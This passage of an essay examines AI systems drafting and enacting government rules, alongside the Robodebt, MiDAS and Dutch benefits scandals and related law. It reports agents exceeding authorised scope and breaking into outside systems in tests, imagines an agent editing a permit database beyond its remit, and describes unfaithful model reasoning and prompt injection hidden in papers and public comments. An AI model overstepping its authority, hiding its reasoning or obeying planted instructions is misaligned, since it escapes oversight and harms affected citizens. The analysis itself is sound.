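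The mistake cost about €2 million a month. Parliament voted to correct it in February, when around €4 million was at risk, according to SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026).

The AI checker probably came after a member of parliament, Aivar Kokk, had found the error, although some accounts credit AI with finding it. SBC News' *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax* (2026) reports that Kokk discovered it, and modparl's *From Slip-Up to Solution* says that a former government chief information officer built the checker in a day, after the mistake. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, writes instead that a member of the public had built an AI checker that flagged the problem. The first two accounts are more detailed and consistent with each other, so their order of events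 is more likely.

Finding a known error is much easier than finding an unknown one. A fair trial would run the checker on hundreds of bills, including many without serious faults, and count its missed errors and false alarms. If it raised 40 false alarms for every real error, officials would soon stop reading its warnings.

The case for using AI to check drafts is still strong. A checker can be wrong often and remain useful, because a person decides what to do about each warning and can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. A system that enacts its own drafts needs a much lower error rate. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, has encouraged parliament to consider AI tools for avoiding errors, and Italy's Chamber of Deputies backs a project that checks bills against drafting standards. Some checks don't need AI. Simple software that compared each version of the gambling bill with the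 one before would have shown that the deleted words had returned.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An agency that makes a rule normally has to explain it, and a court may strike the rule down if the explanation is inadequate. Language models write fluent explanations, but their fluency is poor evidence that the explanations are true.

A test on Romanian laws illustrates how hard it is to measure whether models are reliable. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), researchers gave several models the text of legal changes and asked for the most likely official statement of reasons. Another language model compared each answer with the government's actual statement and scored it from 1 to 5 for covering the same arguments, matching its facts, and overall similarity. A high score would mean that a model could predict a government's public defence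 of a law, but not that the reasons were true or even that they were the government's own. A ministry might justify a subsidy by citing rural jobs when its real purpose was to keep a coalition partner happy, and a model that reproduced the official justification would still get the top score.

When a model chooses a rule, its written reasoning can also leave out what influenced the choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Officials hide their motives too, but a court or a legislature can question them under oath and read their emails, whereas a model's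 account of its own decision is just more output from the same model.

An analyst can check some reasons, especially factual claims, without knowing how the model reached them. If the diesel order includes a claim that a threshold of 43 would prevent two hospital admissions, the analyst can redo the calculation and see whether the cited study exists. Such checks don't help much with a statement that the order "strikes a fair balance", since nobody can look that up.

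### Half the time, four times in five

Putting a rule into force takes a series of actions, so the reliability of AI agents matters as much as the quality of their prose. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and uses the results to estimate each agent's time horizon, which is how long a task can take those people before the agent's success rate falls to 50%.

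The horizon is much shorter when more reliability is required. In November 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Agents have improved quickly since. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. That month the UK AI Security Institute estimated that 80% horizons were doubling roughly every 4.2 months. At that rate, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would grow to a little over three hours in a year.

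Even 80% is a very low standard for government. A benefits office that misapplied new rules in one case out of five would cause a scandal. METR's tasks are also easier to judge than most government work, because a program can usually test whether the software works.

A more reliable agent may still exceed its authority. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

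An agent can exceed its authority even when it does a task well. An agent told to put the diesel order into force might find that the list of exempt vehicles is out of date and correct it by editing the city's permit database. The correction might be right, but the council gave the agent power over the order, not over permits, and a driver who lost an exemption would have no decision by an authorised official to challenge. A more capable agent could make the problem worse, since it would find more ways to complete the task.

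Access controls can help by making the permit database reject the agent's changes, much as the small program on Aave's blockchain limited what the risk software could do. But the city would have to anticipate which systems the agent might reach, and some duties are impossible to write as permissions. If the agent is allowed to grant exemptions, for example, access controls can't ensure that it grants only those the council would have wanted.

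### Fifty steps in a row

Long procedures demand very high reliability at each step. Suppose that putting one order into force takes 50 steps, such as confirming the legal power, checking the map, notifying the hospitals, publishing the text, and updating the signs and cameras. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 succeed is

*P = p^50*

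If the chance that each step succeeds (*p*) is 99%, the chance that every step in an order succeeds (*P*) is about 61%. If *p* is 99.9%, *P* is about 95%. A city that issued 100 such orders a year could expect at least one failed step in about 39 of them at the lower rate and about five at the higher rate.

Real steps are rarely independent. Errors often cluster in difficult cases, which makes the overall success rate higher than the formula predicts. Suppose that nine orders in ten are routine, with a 99.9% chance of success at each step, and one in ten is unusual, with a 90.9% chance. The average is still 99% a step, but all 50 steps succeed in about 86% of orders. Among the unusual orders, however, the procedure succeeds less than 1% of the time. These may well be the orders the city most needs to get right, such as one issued during a wildfire.

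Dependence between steps can also make failure more likely. An agent may do well on steps tested separately but lose track of earlier decisions as the record grows. If it succeeds at each of the first 25 steps 99% of the time and each of the remaining 25 steps 98% of the time, it completes the whole procedure only about 47% of the time.

The formula also treats every failure as final and equally serious. An agent that notices a failed upload can try again. But if it misreads the legal power in step 1, it can carry out the other 49 steps perfectly and still enact an unlawful order. A city therefore needs to know how many errors its agent makes, which ones it notices, and which ones can be undone.

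### Text written to steer the model

Governments have to read text from people who want something from them. This creates an unusual risk when a language model does the reading, because it receives its instructions and the material it is working on both as text. A person can hide an instruction in a document and hope the model follows it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 academic papers with hidden instructions to AI systems used by reviewers, such as a command to give only a positive review. The instructions were often in white or tiny letters. A company could hide a similar instruction in a comment on a proposed rule, telling a language model to describe the company's objection as widely shared. An official reading the printed comment would not notice the instruction.

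People can also manipulate a consultation without hidden text, by flooding it with fake comments. The American communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million submitted by one college student. Many fake comments at that time used repeated wording, which made them easier to spot, but language models can give each one its own style and life story. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on a health programme in Idaho, more than half of the total. People he asked to tell them from real comments did no better than guessing.

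Stokel-Walker reports that Britain already has an AI tool for objecting to planning applications. It may help someone who has a good objection but writes badly, and a government shouldn't ignore her because she used software. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, suggests limiting each citizen to one contribution. That would stop one person from flooding the government with submissions, but people would have to prove who they are, which could silence a worker who wants to report her employer anonymously.

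A well-funded group that knows which model an agency uses can also try thousands of versions of its argument on the same model, then submit the one that shifts the summary or the draft furthest in its favour. Lobbyists have always rehearsed their arguments, but they had no exact copy of the official to practise on. The American transport department, for example, plans to draft rules with Gemini, a model family that the public can also use.

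Agencies can reduce the risk of manipulation by stripping out hidden text, grouping near-identical comments, and keeping the model that reads comments separate from any system that can act. But no known filter reliably catches every malicious instruction written in ordinary language. If a person approves each rule, a manipulated summary can affect the law only if she is persuaded by it. In a system that enacts its own rules, an instruction in a stranger's comment could change the law without that check.

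### One model in many agencies

Suppose 40 agencies each write a rule based on the same legal definition, and each has a 5% chance of misreading it. If they work independently, about two of the rules will be wrong, and comparing them with the other 38 will make the mistakes easier to notice. If all 40 agencies use one model that reads the definition the same way every time, and it also has a 5% chance of misreading it, the expected number of wrong rules is still two, but either all 40 will be wrong or none will. Agencies then can't find a misreading by comparing their rules, because every rule contains it.

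Buying models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes were becoming more similar as models improved. Both results come largely from test questions with fixed answers, so the overlap in legal drafting could be higher or lower.

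This overlap in errors makes a second model less useful as a check on the first. In the same 50-step procedure, with an error rate of 1% at each step, a checker that catches nine errors in ten cuts the rate to 0.1%, and the whole procedure then succeeds 95% of the time. If the checker misses half the errors because it tends to make them itself, the procedure succeeds only 78% of the time. A human lawyer or a simple program that looks up every citation may add more protection than a second model that scores better on tests, because the lawyer or program is likely to make different errors from the first model.

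Using one model everywhere makes it more likely that two people in the same situation get the same treatment, and it lets the government correct a fault in one place. But it also ties every agency to one supplier. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School, told Stokel-Walker that outages, sudden changes to a model, or pressure from its vendor could change decisions. Correcting the model also does not change the rules it has already written. Each of the 40 agencies would still have to amend its own rule and find the people it had wrongly charged or refused.

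## What happened when governments let automated rules run unchecked?

Several governments have had to find and repay large numbers of people whom they wrongly charged or refused benefits with the help of software. The best-documented cases are Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS system for detecting unemployment fraud, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. People, not AI systems, chose the policy in each case. Robodebt and MiDAS mostly applied simple rules, and the Dutch tax office used a machine-learning model only to select applications for checking. But all three governments applied a harsh rule to many people after removing or weakening the step at which an official might have noticed a mistake.

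### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but employers reported earnings to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services used software to spread those earnings evenly over the period and compare the result with the income the person had reported. When the averaged figure was higher, the person had to go online and explain the difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't prove their explanation, the department claimed a debt.

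Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and rightly draws benefits with no income from January to June. She earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the next 13. If her employer's record covers the whole year, the software calculates

*A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000*

and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. She truthfully reported no income while she was on benefits, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified benefit that pays A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, that income would have cut her payment to A$100. The department would therefore demand A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, from someone who owed nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring her bill to A$6,435.

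Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady pay. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, analysed government data and found that almost none of the recipients who earned money had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter.

The department had used averaging before, but in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes what changed. Compliance officers used to speak to the recipient, examine the file and, if necessary, demand records from the employer before deciding whether a debt existed. They had reviewed about 20,000 files for each year. The new scheme targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, and the department expected to handle most of them without staff. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with pay records from five years earlier.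 A whistleblower reported that officers weren't allowed to check the software's results against evidence the recipient or employer had already supplied.

The department's pilot suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. It expanded the scheme anyway, and by the end of 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials in two departments withheld information that could have ended the scheme. The Royal Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them.

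In November 2019, after the scheme had run for more than four years, the government announced that it would no longer claim debts from averaged income alone. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment (Beach, 2026), puts the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more against about 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them. No inquiry seems to have measured how many of the debts would have been wrong under a proper calculation. That figure matters less because the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for any debt based only on averaging.

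Victims got their money back, and in 2021 the court approved a further settlement of about A$112 million. New evidence from the Royal Commission then reopened the case. In June 2026 Beach set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved another A$475 million, including A$35 million for the company that had funded the lawsuit. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of a victim's death. InQueensland (2023) reports that the scheme was supposed to save A$4.7 billion. By the time of the Royal Commission's report, it had saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million before the latest settlement.

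### MiDAS

Michigan also wanted to recover money. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession, and that an audit suggested it had missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired private companies to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which began deciding fraud cases in October 2013.

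The software compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. If the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as fraud. It could also spread a quarter's wages evenly across the weeks, the same error Robodebt made, but over a shorter period. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value. It later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*.

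Michigan used an automated system to accuse about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in less than two years. The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from the state's own re-examination of its cases and applies to findings that no person had reviewed, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* explains. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports an almost identical rate from the state auditor, who found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. This is weaker evidence because innocent people are more likely to appeal, so the result alone could exaggerate the problem. The auditor also found that the agency had failed to give people proper notice, so many couldn't appeal in time.

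The state seized wages and tax refunds, and some of the accused lost their homes or went bankrupt. When lawyers challenged the findings, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence of fraud. After public criticism and a lawsuit, the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and began refunding people. In the lawsuit over their other losses, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the victims could receive damages, and Michigan Public (2022) reported a $20 million settlement that October. A judge gave it final approval in January 2024.

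About 8,100 people were eligible for a share of the $20 million settlement, or roughly $2,500 each before legal fees, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The settlement covered only people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015. Someone whose wages the state first took in 2014 could get a refund but no share, although he had lived with the accusation for longer. The Michigan Attorney General (2022) called the settlement fair compensation.

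### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether they had qualified. A small mistake could cost a parent the whole year's benefit. Suppose a mother received €9,000 towards a childcare bill of €10,000 and had to pay the other €1,000 herself, but paid only €900. The tax office could demand back all €9,000, while a proportionate rule might have cost her about €100.

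Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that this happened to tens of thousands of parents between 2004 and 2019. The treatment grew harsher over time. According to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), from 2012 the tax office regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share, and it treated dual nationality as suspicious. Parents lost the benefit without being told why. Many also lost their homes, and social workers took more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care.

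Software had a smaller role in the Dutch case than in Australia or Michigan. From 2013, the tax office used a model trained on earlier cases to give applications a risk score, with nationality among its inputs. Officials examined the high-scoring applications, but the model didn't show them the reasons for the scores. One witness at the parliamentary hearings insisted that these "were not automated decisions", because someone had deliberately made them, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023).

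The Dutch case is therefore a warning about human review as well as automation. Officials saw the files and judges heard appeals, but the officials believed the law required full repayment, and the highest administrative court agreed until October 2019, when it allowed smaller repayments. Until then, people at every stage could review a case, but they did not consider whether the punishment fitted the mistake. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' main inquiry, blames the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts, and finds that the administrative courts knew how devastating the policy was.

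Nobody appears to have measured an overall error rate in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. That would be difficult because the rule itself was unjust, and an official who applied it correctly could still ruin a family over €100. The all-or-nothing rule ended when the court reversed its position, and a first parliamentary report in December 2020 brought down the government a few weeks later. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000. There were about 40,000 of them by 2025, so the basic payments alone total around €1.2 billion, and many parents have larger claims. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that some victims welcomed the inquiry's findings but said nothing had yet changed in their own lives.

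### What carries over to AI that makes policy

The most obvious lesson is that automated systems can make more mistakes because they handle more cases in less time. Australian officers used to review about 20,000 files for each year of data, and at its height Robodebt sent more notices than that every week. Even if the software had been as accurate as the officers, it would have made around 50 times as many mistakes in the same period. A faulty rule enacted by an AI system could reach everyone it covered on the same day.

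Automation also moved the work of finding errors from the government to the people it accused. The Australian woman in the example has to find old payslips, the Michigan claimant has to find out that the questionnaire exists, and the Dutch mother has to answer an accusation nobody has explained. A general rule could be even harder to challenge. The plumber kept out of the city centre by a threshold of 43 can prove that his van is clean, but he can't easily prove that the threshold should have been 50.

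All three governments ignored warnings or acted on them late, partly because of money. Robodebt's managers measured success by the number of reviews and the savings achieved. The scheme did very well on those measures because a false debt counted as a saving if a frightened person paid it. A closed-loop policy with savings as its objective would have had the same fault. Its software would have used averaging more because averaging increased the measured savings, and no official would have needed to suppress the bad news.

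Other features of these cases don't apply to AI systems. The averaging error is little evidence of what modern AI can do, since a language model that could read payslips might well notice that the woman's job had ended in December. But Robodebt's formula was fixed and simple, so a lawyer could find the fault by hand. If a language model had weighed each person's file differently, lawyers would have had more trouble showing that thousands of cases contained the same mistake.

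These three scandals are also failures that became famous. Automated systems that work, such as those that increase pensions on time, don't lead to royal commissions. The scandals therefore can't show how often automated government goes wrong, but they do show how long a government can let a failure continue.

In November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, warned that Australia risked repeating Robodebt. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* describes one of the centre's examples, a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. The tool often underestimates what they need, and the assessors who use it aren't allowed to correct the result.

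### Who answered for the harm?

Philosophers have long worried that automation might leave nobody to blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that a person is responsible for a machine's actions only if she can predict and control them. A machine that changes its own rules as it learns may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee. It would then be unfair to hold either responsible, and the machine can't bear responsibility itself. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

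In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem, in which a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. The person is usually the nearest operator, such as a pilot who has to take over when the autopilot switches off. Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

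Robodebt did not create the responsibility gap Matthias described, because its formula never changed by itself and warnings about its results had come from a pilot, tribunals and lawyers. The Royal Commission could therefore criticise particular people. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) names two of them: Scott Morrison, the minister who launched the scheme and later became prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services.

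Holding individuals accountable was much harder than criticising them. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate because, it said, it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and couldn't punish anyone, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. The NACC later investigated, and in March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Both had already retired, and The Point (2026) reports that the NACC found too little admissible evidence to establish criminal offences.

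The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corruption. It attributed Morrison's failure to recognise misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed this as a rejection of the Royal Commission's finding that he had misled Cabinet. A separate inquiry into public servants' conduct found 12 breaches by Campbell and 13 by her successor, Renée Leon, SBS reports. It also found breaches by ten other officials but didn't name them.

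This record doesn't fit Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone well. Withnell and Wilson held senior posts, and the commission found that they had deliberately misled others, which is different from taking the blame for a machine they couldn't control. None of the inquiries made scapegoats of the call-centre staff. The benefit recipients came closest to Elish's description. In 2018 the government defended averaging to the Ombudsman by saying it was used only when a person hadn't taken the chance to provide information. That explanation made recipients responsible for the formula's mistake. Elish was writing about operators, so this stretches her idea, but the effect on blame was similar.

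In the Netherlands, blame was spread so widely that it is hard to say what any one person answered for. According to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020), the first parliamentary report singled out Eric Wiebes, the former junior finance minister, who had known about the harsh treatment and the lack of legal protection. He and the rest of the cabinet resigned, but Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after the next election. In Michigan, Carr connects the lawsuit with later changes in the unemployment agency's leadership. But Steve Gray, the director who left in 2020, had fought the false accusations as a lawyer before taking the job, so his departure is poor evidence that anyone answered for MiDAS.

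Both ideas would fit an AI policymaker better than they fit these cases. If a system wrote a harmful rule that nobody had predicted, the officials in charge could truthfully say they hadn't known. The natural reply is that they chose to give power to something they couldn't predict, and can be held responsible for that choice. Elish's worry applies most clearly at level 3 of the delegation scale, where the duty officer with forty notices to read in an evening has just enough formal authority to be blamed for the one she missed.

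### Human officials also make mistakes at scale

Defenders of automation can point out that people run bad systems too. In the Dutch scandal, officials made the decisions and judges approved them. More than a decade before Robodebt, Australian benefits officials began using a related shortcut, income apportionment, which spread a payslip across days in two different benefit periods. They used it from at least 2003 until 2020, and the Ombudsman found in 2023 that it was also unlawful and might have affected tens of thousands of debts.

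Michigan provides the closest thing to a direct comparison of fraud findings made with and without human involvement. When the state finished reviewing its findings in 2017, it reported that 85% of about 40,000 fully automatic ones were wrong. (The earlier figure of 93% came from the first batch it reviewed.) Staff had taken some part in another 22,600 or so findings, and 44% of those were wrong, which is about half the automatic error rate but still a bad failure for an agency accusing people of fraud. Human involvement may not explain all of the difference, because the agency didn't assign cases to staff at random and they may have received the clearer ones. Staff also worked with the same software and the same suspicious assumptions.

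A fair comparison should also count how easily a government can repair its mistakes. Automated mistakes are easier to repair because a formula makes the same error every time and leaves a record. Once Australia accepted that income averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts that depended on it and refund hundreds of thousands of people. Dutch officials, by contrast, have had to examine parents' files one at a time, and some families have waited years for a decision.

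## What does the law allow?

Robodebt ended when the Australian government conceded that it had no legal basis for debts calculated by averaging income. A government that wanted an AI system to make policy would have to address two separate legal questions much earlier: whether software may hold the power to make rules, and whether an official who holds that power may adopt a rule that software wrote.

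In Albania, the United States, France, Germany and the European Union, the law gives rule-making power to particular people and institutions, and no court appears to have let software hold it. An official may generally adopt a text that software wrote, but no court seems to have decided how closely she must examine it first.

### The Albanian ruling on Diella

Albania's Constitutional Court could have decided whether an AI system can be a minister, but it did not. Thirty-nine opposition deputies had challenged parts of two presidential decrees from September 2025, which appointed the prime minister and his cabinet. Both decrees also made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella, an AI system, as a "virtual minister". The deputies argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure, and a new duty for the prime minister, without any basis in the constitution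 or the law. The court dismissed their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

In its notice of the decision, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reprints, the court considered three grounds on which it might have heard the case:

- It can review general rules. But these passages applied to one person, the prime minister, and did not by themselves create new powers or structures.
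- It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers. But the deputies lacked standing to bring one, because they were not a party to such a dispute and the decrees had not directly affected their own powers.
- It can check whether an official is eligible for office. But Diella, whatever the decrees called it, was not an official.

*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the virtual minister, Diella, is a program without legal capacity, so the rules on who may become a minister don't apply to it. Because Diella did not legally count as an appointee, the court could not examine its appointment, although it could examine the appointment of a human minister who failed to meet those rules.

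The Bosnian broadcaster ATV reports that the court dismissed the request because of the limits of its jurisdiction and did not confirm that Diella's appointment was constitutional. The ruling therefore does not approve AI ministers. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have struck the provisions down. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), they argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They rejected the idea that calling Diella a minister was just a matter of political image.

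The majority stated a principle that applies well beyond Diella. Public powers come from the constitution and the law, which assign them to particular officials. A technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace such a power, and the competent official remains responsible for whatever she does through AI. Under this principle, an official can use software when she makes rules, but the software can't hold the power to make them.

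But she must meet certain conditions to use it. According to Radio Nacional (2026), the court wanted a clear and foreseeable legal basis for AI in the exercise of public power, especially where the results could affect people's rights. Institutions must also ensure human oversight, protect personal data, prevent discrimination, and be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. Albania had little of this in place when Diella took its title. In December 2025 the Albanian civil-society organisations AHC and SCIDEV found that the country's existing instruments offered technical guidance but no clear legal obligations or oversight mechanism (*AI and Human Rights*, 2025).

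The legal force of the court's conditions is uncertain, because the court didn't need them to dismiss the case. One judge who agreed with the result thought the court should have stopped once it found that the decrees weren't general rules. He warned that the additional reasoning could make related cases harder to bring later, because courts don't normally reopen settled questions. A company that lost a public contract because of Diella would have a more concrete complaint than the deputies did. It could ask a court which official had actually made the decision, and whether that official had the authority to make it that way.

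### Who may make rules in the United States

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but agencies write most federal rules. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let them do so if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Supreme Court has interpreted this requirement generously and has not struck down a grant of power to an agency on this ground since 1935. It has been more suspicious of grants to private parties, and in 1936 it rejected a law that let large coal producers help set wages and hours for their smaller competitors.

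In 2017 Coglianese and Lehr argued that machine-made rules could fit within this doctrine. They reasoned that machine learning requires a precise objective, which would give an agency a clearer goal than many statutes do. They also thought the concern about private parties did not apply to algorithms, which have no business interests. In their view, the official still holds the power and uses the software as a tool.

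Both arguments are weaker for language models, because these models don't need a precise objective and private companies usually train them. If the Department of Transportation asks Gemini to draft a rule on driverless taxis, the draft will come from a Google product, and Google's parent company also owns Waymo, a driverless taxi firm. Nothing suggests that Google has trained Gemini to favour Waymo. But the department hasn't chosen Gemini's objective, and Coglianese and Lehr were defending algorithms whose objective the agency itself would choose.

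A Supreme Court decision offers more support for automation, although it did not involve AI. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a charge on telecommunications companies that pays for services in poor and rural areas. A private non-profit company projects the programme's costs every quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the projection to set the charge. If the FCC takes no action within 14 days, the charge counts as approved. This is close to level 3 on the delegation scale, with a company in place of an AI system. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the company only advises and the FCC makes the final decision.

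A lawyer for an AI system could argue that an agency also keeps the final say when it has two weeks to reject the system's output. The comparison works best when the system only does arithmetic. The FCC's rules forbid the company to make policy or interpret unclear parts of the law, and the company's figures go into a formula the FCC set. Software that chose which vehicles to ban would be making policy, which the company may not do.

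The Constitution's rules on appointing officers are a bigger obstacle at level 5. The president appoints senior officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress can let the president, the courts or heads of departments appoint junior ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that only properly appointed officers may exercise "significant authority", which included making rules for federal elections. The Constitution also requires officers to take an oath and allows Congress to impeach them, neither of which makes sense for a program. Courts would therefore probably strike down a statute that let software issue federal rules alone, but Congress has never passed one.

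When someone issues a rule without the legal power to do so, an authorized official can sometimes fix the defect by approving the rule later. In 2016 a career employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signed a rule that extended tobacco regulation to e-cigarettes. Vaping businesses argued that she wasn't an officer and had no power to issue it. A federal appeals court rejected their challenge in 2020 because the FDA's commissioner had later ratified the rule as part of a general approval of earlier agency actions.

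If an agency let software issue rules for a month without publishing proposals, taking comments or explaining its decisions, the secretary could not fix those omissions by approving all the rules on the last day. The FDA had already taken all three steps for its e-cigarette rule when it relied on later approval.

### Notice, comments and reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, a federal agency making a rule must normally publish its proposal, let the public comment, answer the significant comments, explain the final rule, and publish it at least 30 days before it takes effect. The same requirements apply when an agency amends or repeals a rule, so an agency that used SweetREX to delete regulations would still have to meet them.

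Courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under the Supreme Court's test, which Ascher (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, an agency fails if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The test comes from a 1983 case that the Department of Transportation's road-safety agency lost because it had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts without properly considering whether to require airbags alone. The department could lose in the same way if a language model drafting a rule overlooked an obvious alternative. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, so they would not defer to one written by Gemini.

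If a federal agency were responsible for the diesel restriction, the APA would ordinarily prevent it from proposing a new threshold in the afternoon and enforcing it the next morning. There is an exception for "good cause", such as an emergency, but an agency could hardly invoke it every day. It could instead put a complete formula through the APA's procedure once, then apply whatever threshold the formula gives. That seems sound unless the software rewrites the formula, because the public would then have commented on a rule that is no longer in force.

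The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019). The federal health department had changed how it calculated payments to hospitals with many poor patients, and revealed the change by posting a table of figures on its website. The Court held that the department should have given notice and taken comments first. It relied on the Medicare statute, which is stricter than the APA here, but the case still shows that changing a number can be a legal act that requires notice and comment, even if the agency treats it as a technical update.

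None of this directly settles whether an official must think about a rule before she signs it. Ascher argues that she must. An agency has to consider the relevant factors, respond to comments, and keep an open mind on important questions, and he doubts that anyone can do this by proofreading a model's output. The agency would have to confirm the reasoning independently, which might take as much human work as an ordinary rule. If he is right, Gemini's 20-minute drafts would save the Department of Transportation far less time than it hopes. A 1981 case gives him some support. The judges accepted a computer model that the Environmental Protection Agency had used to set limits for power stations, on the basis that responsibility for the policy stayed "with the agency rather than the computer". But Ascher calls the argument against rubber-stamping "untested".

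In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry concludes that the department's plan will probably fail under the APA. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, and she accepts elsewhere in the memo that nobody knows whether a Gemini-drafted rule would survive in court. Her argument for a required human role also comes from Governing for Impact, where Ascher works, so Skerry and Ascher don't provide independent support for it.

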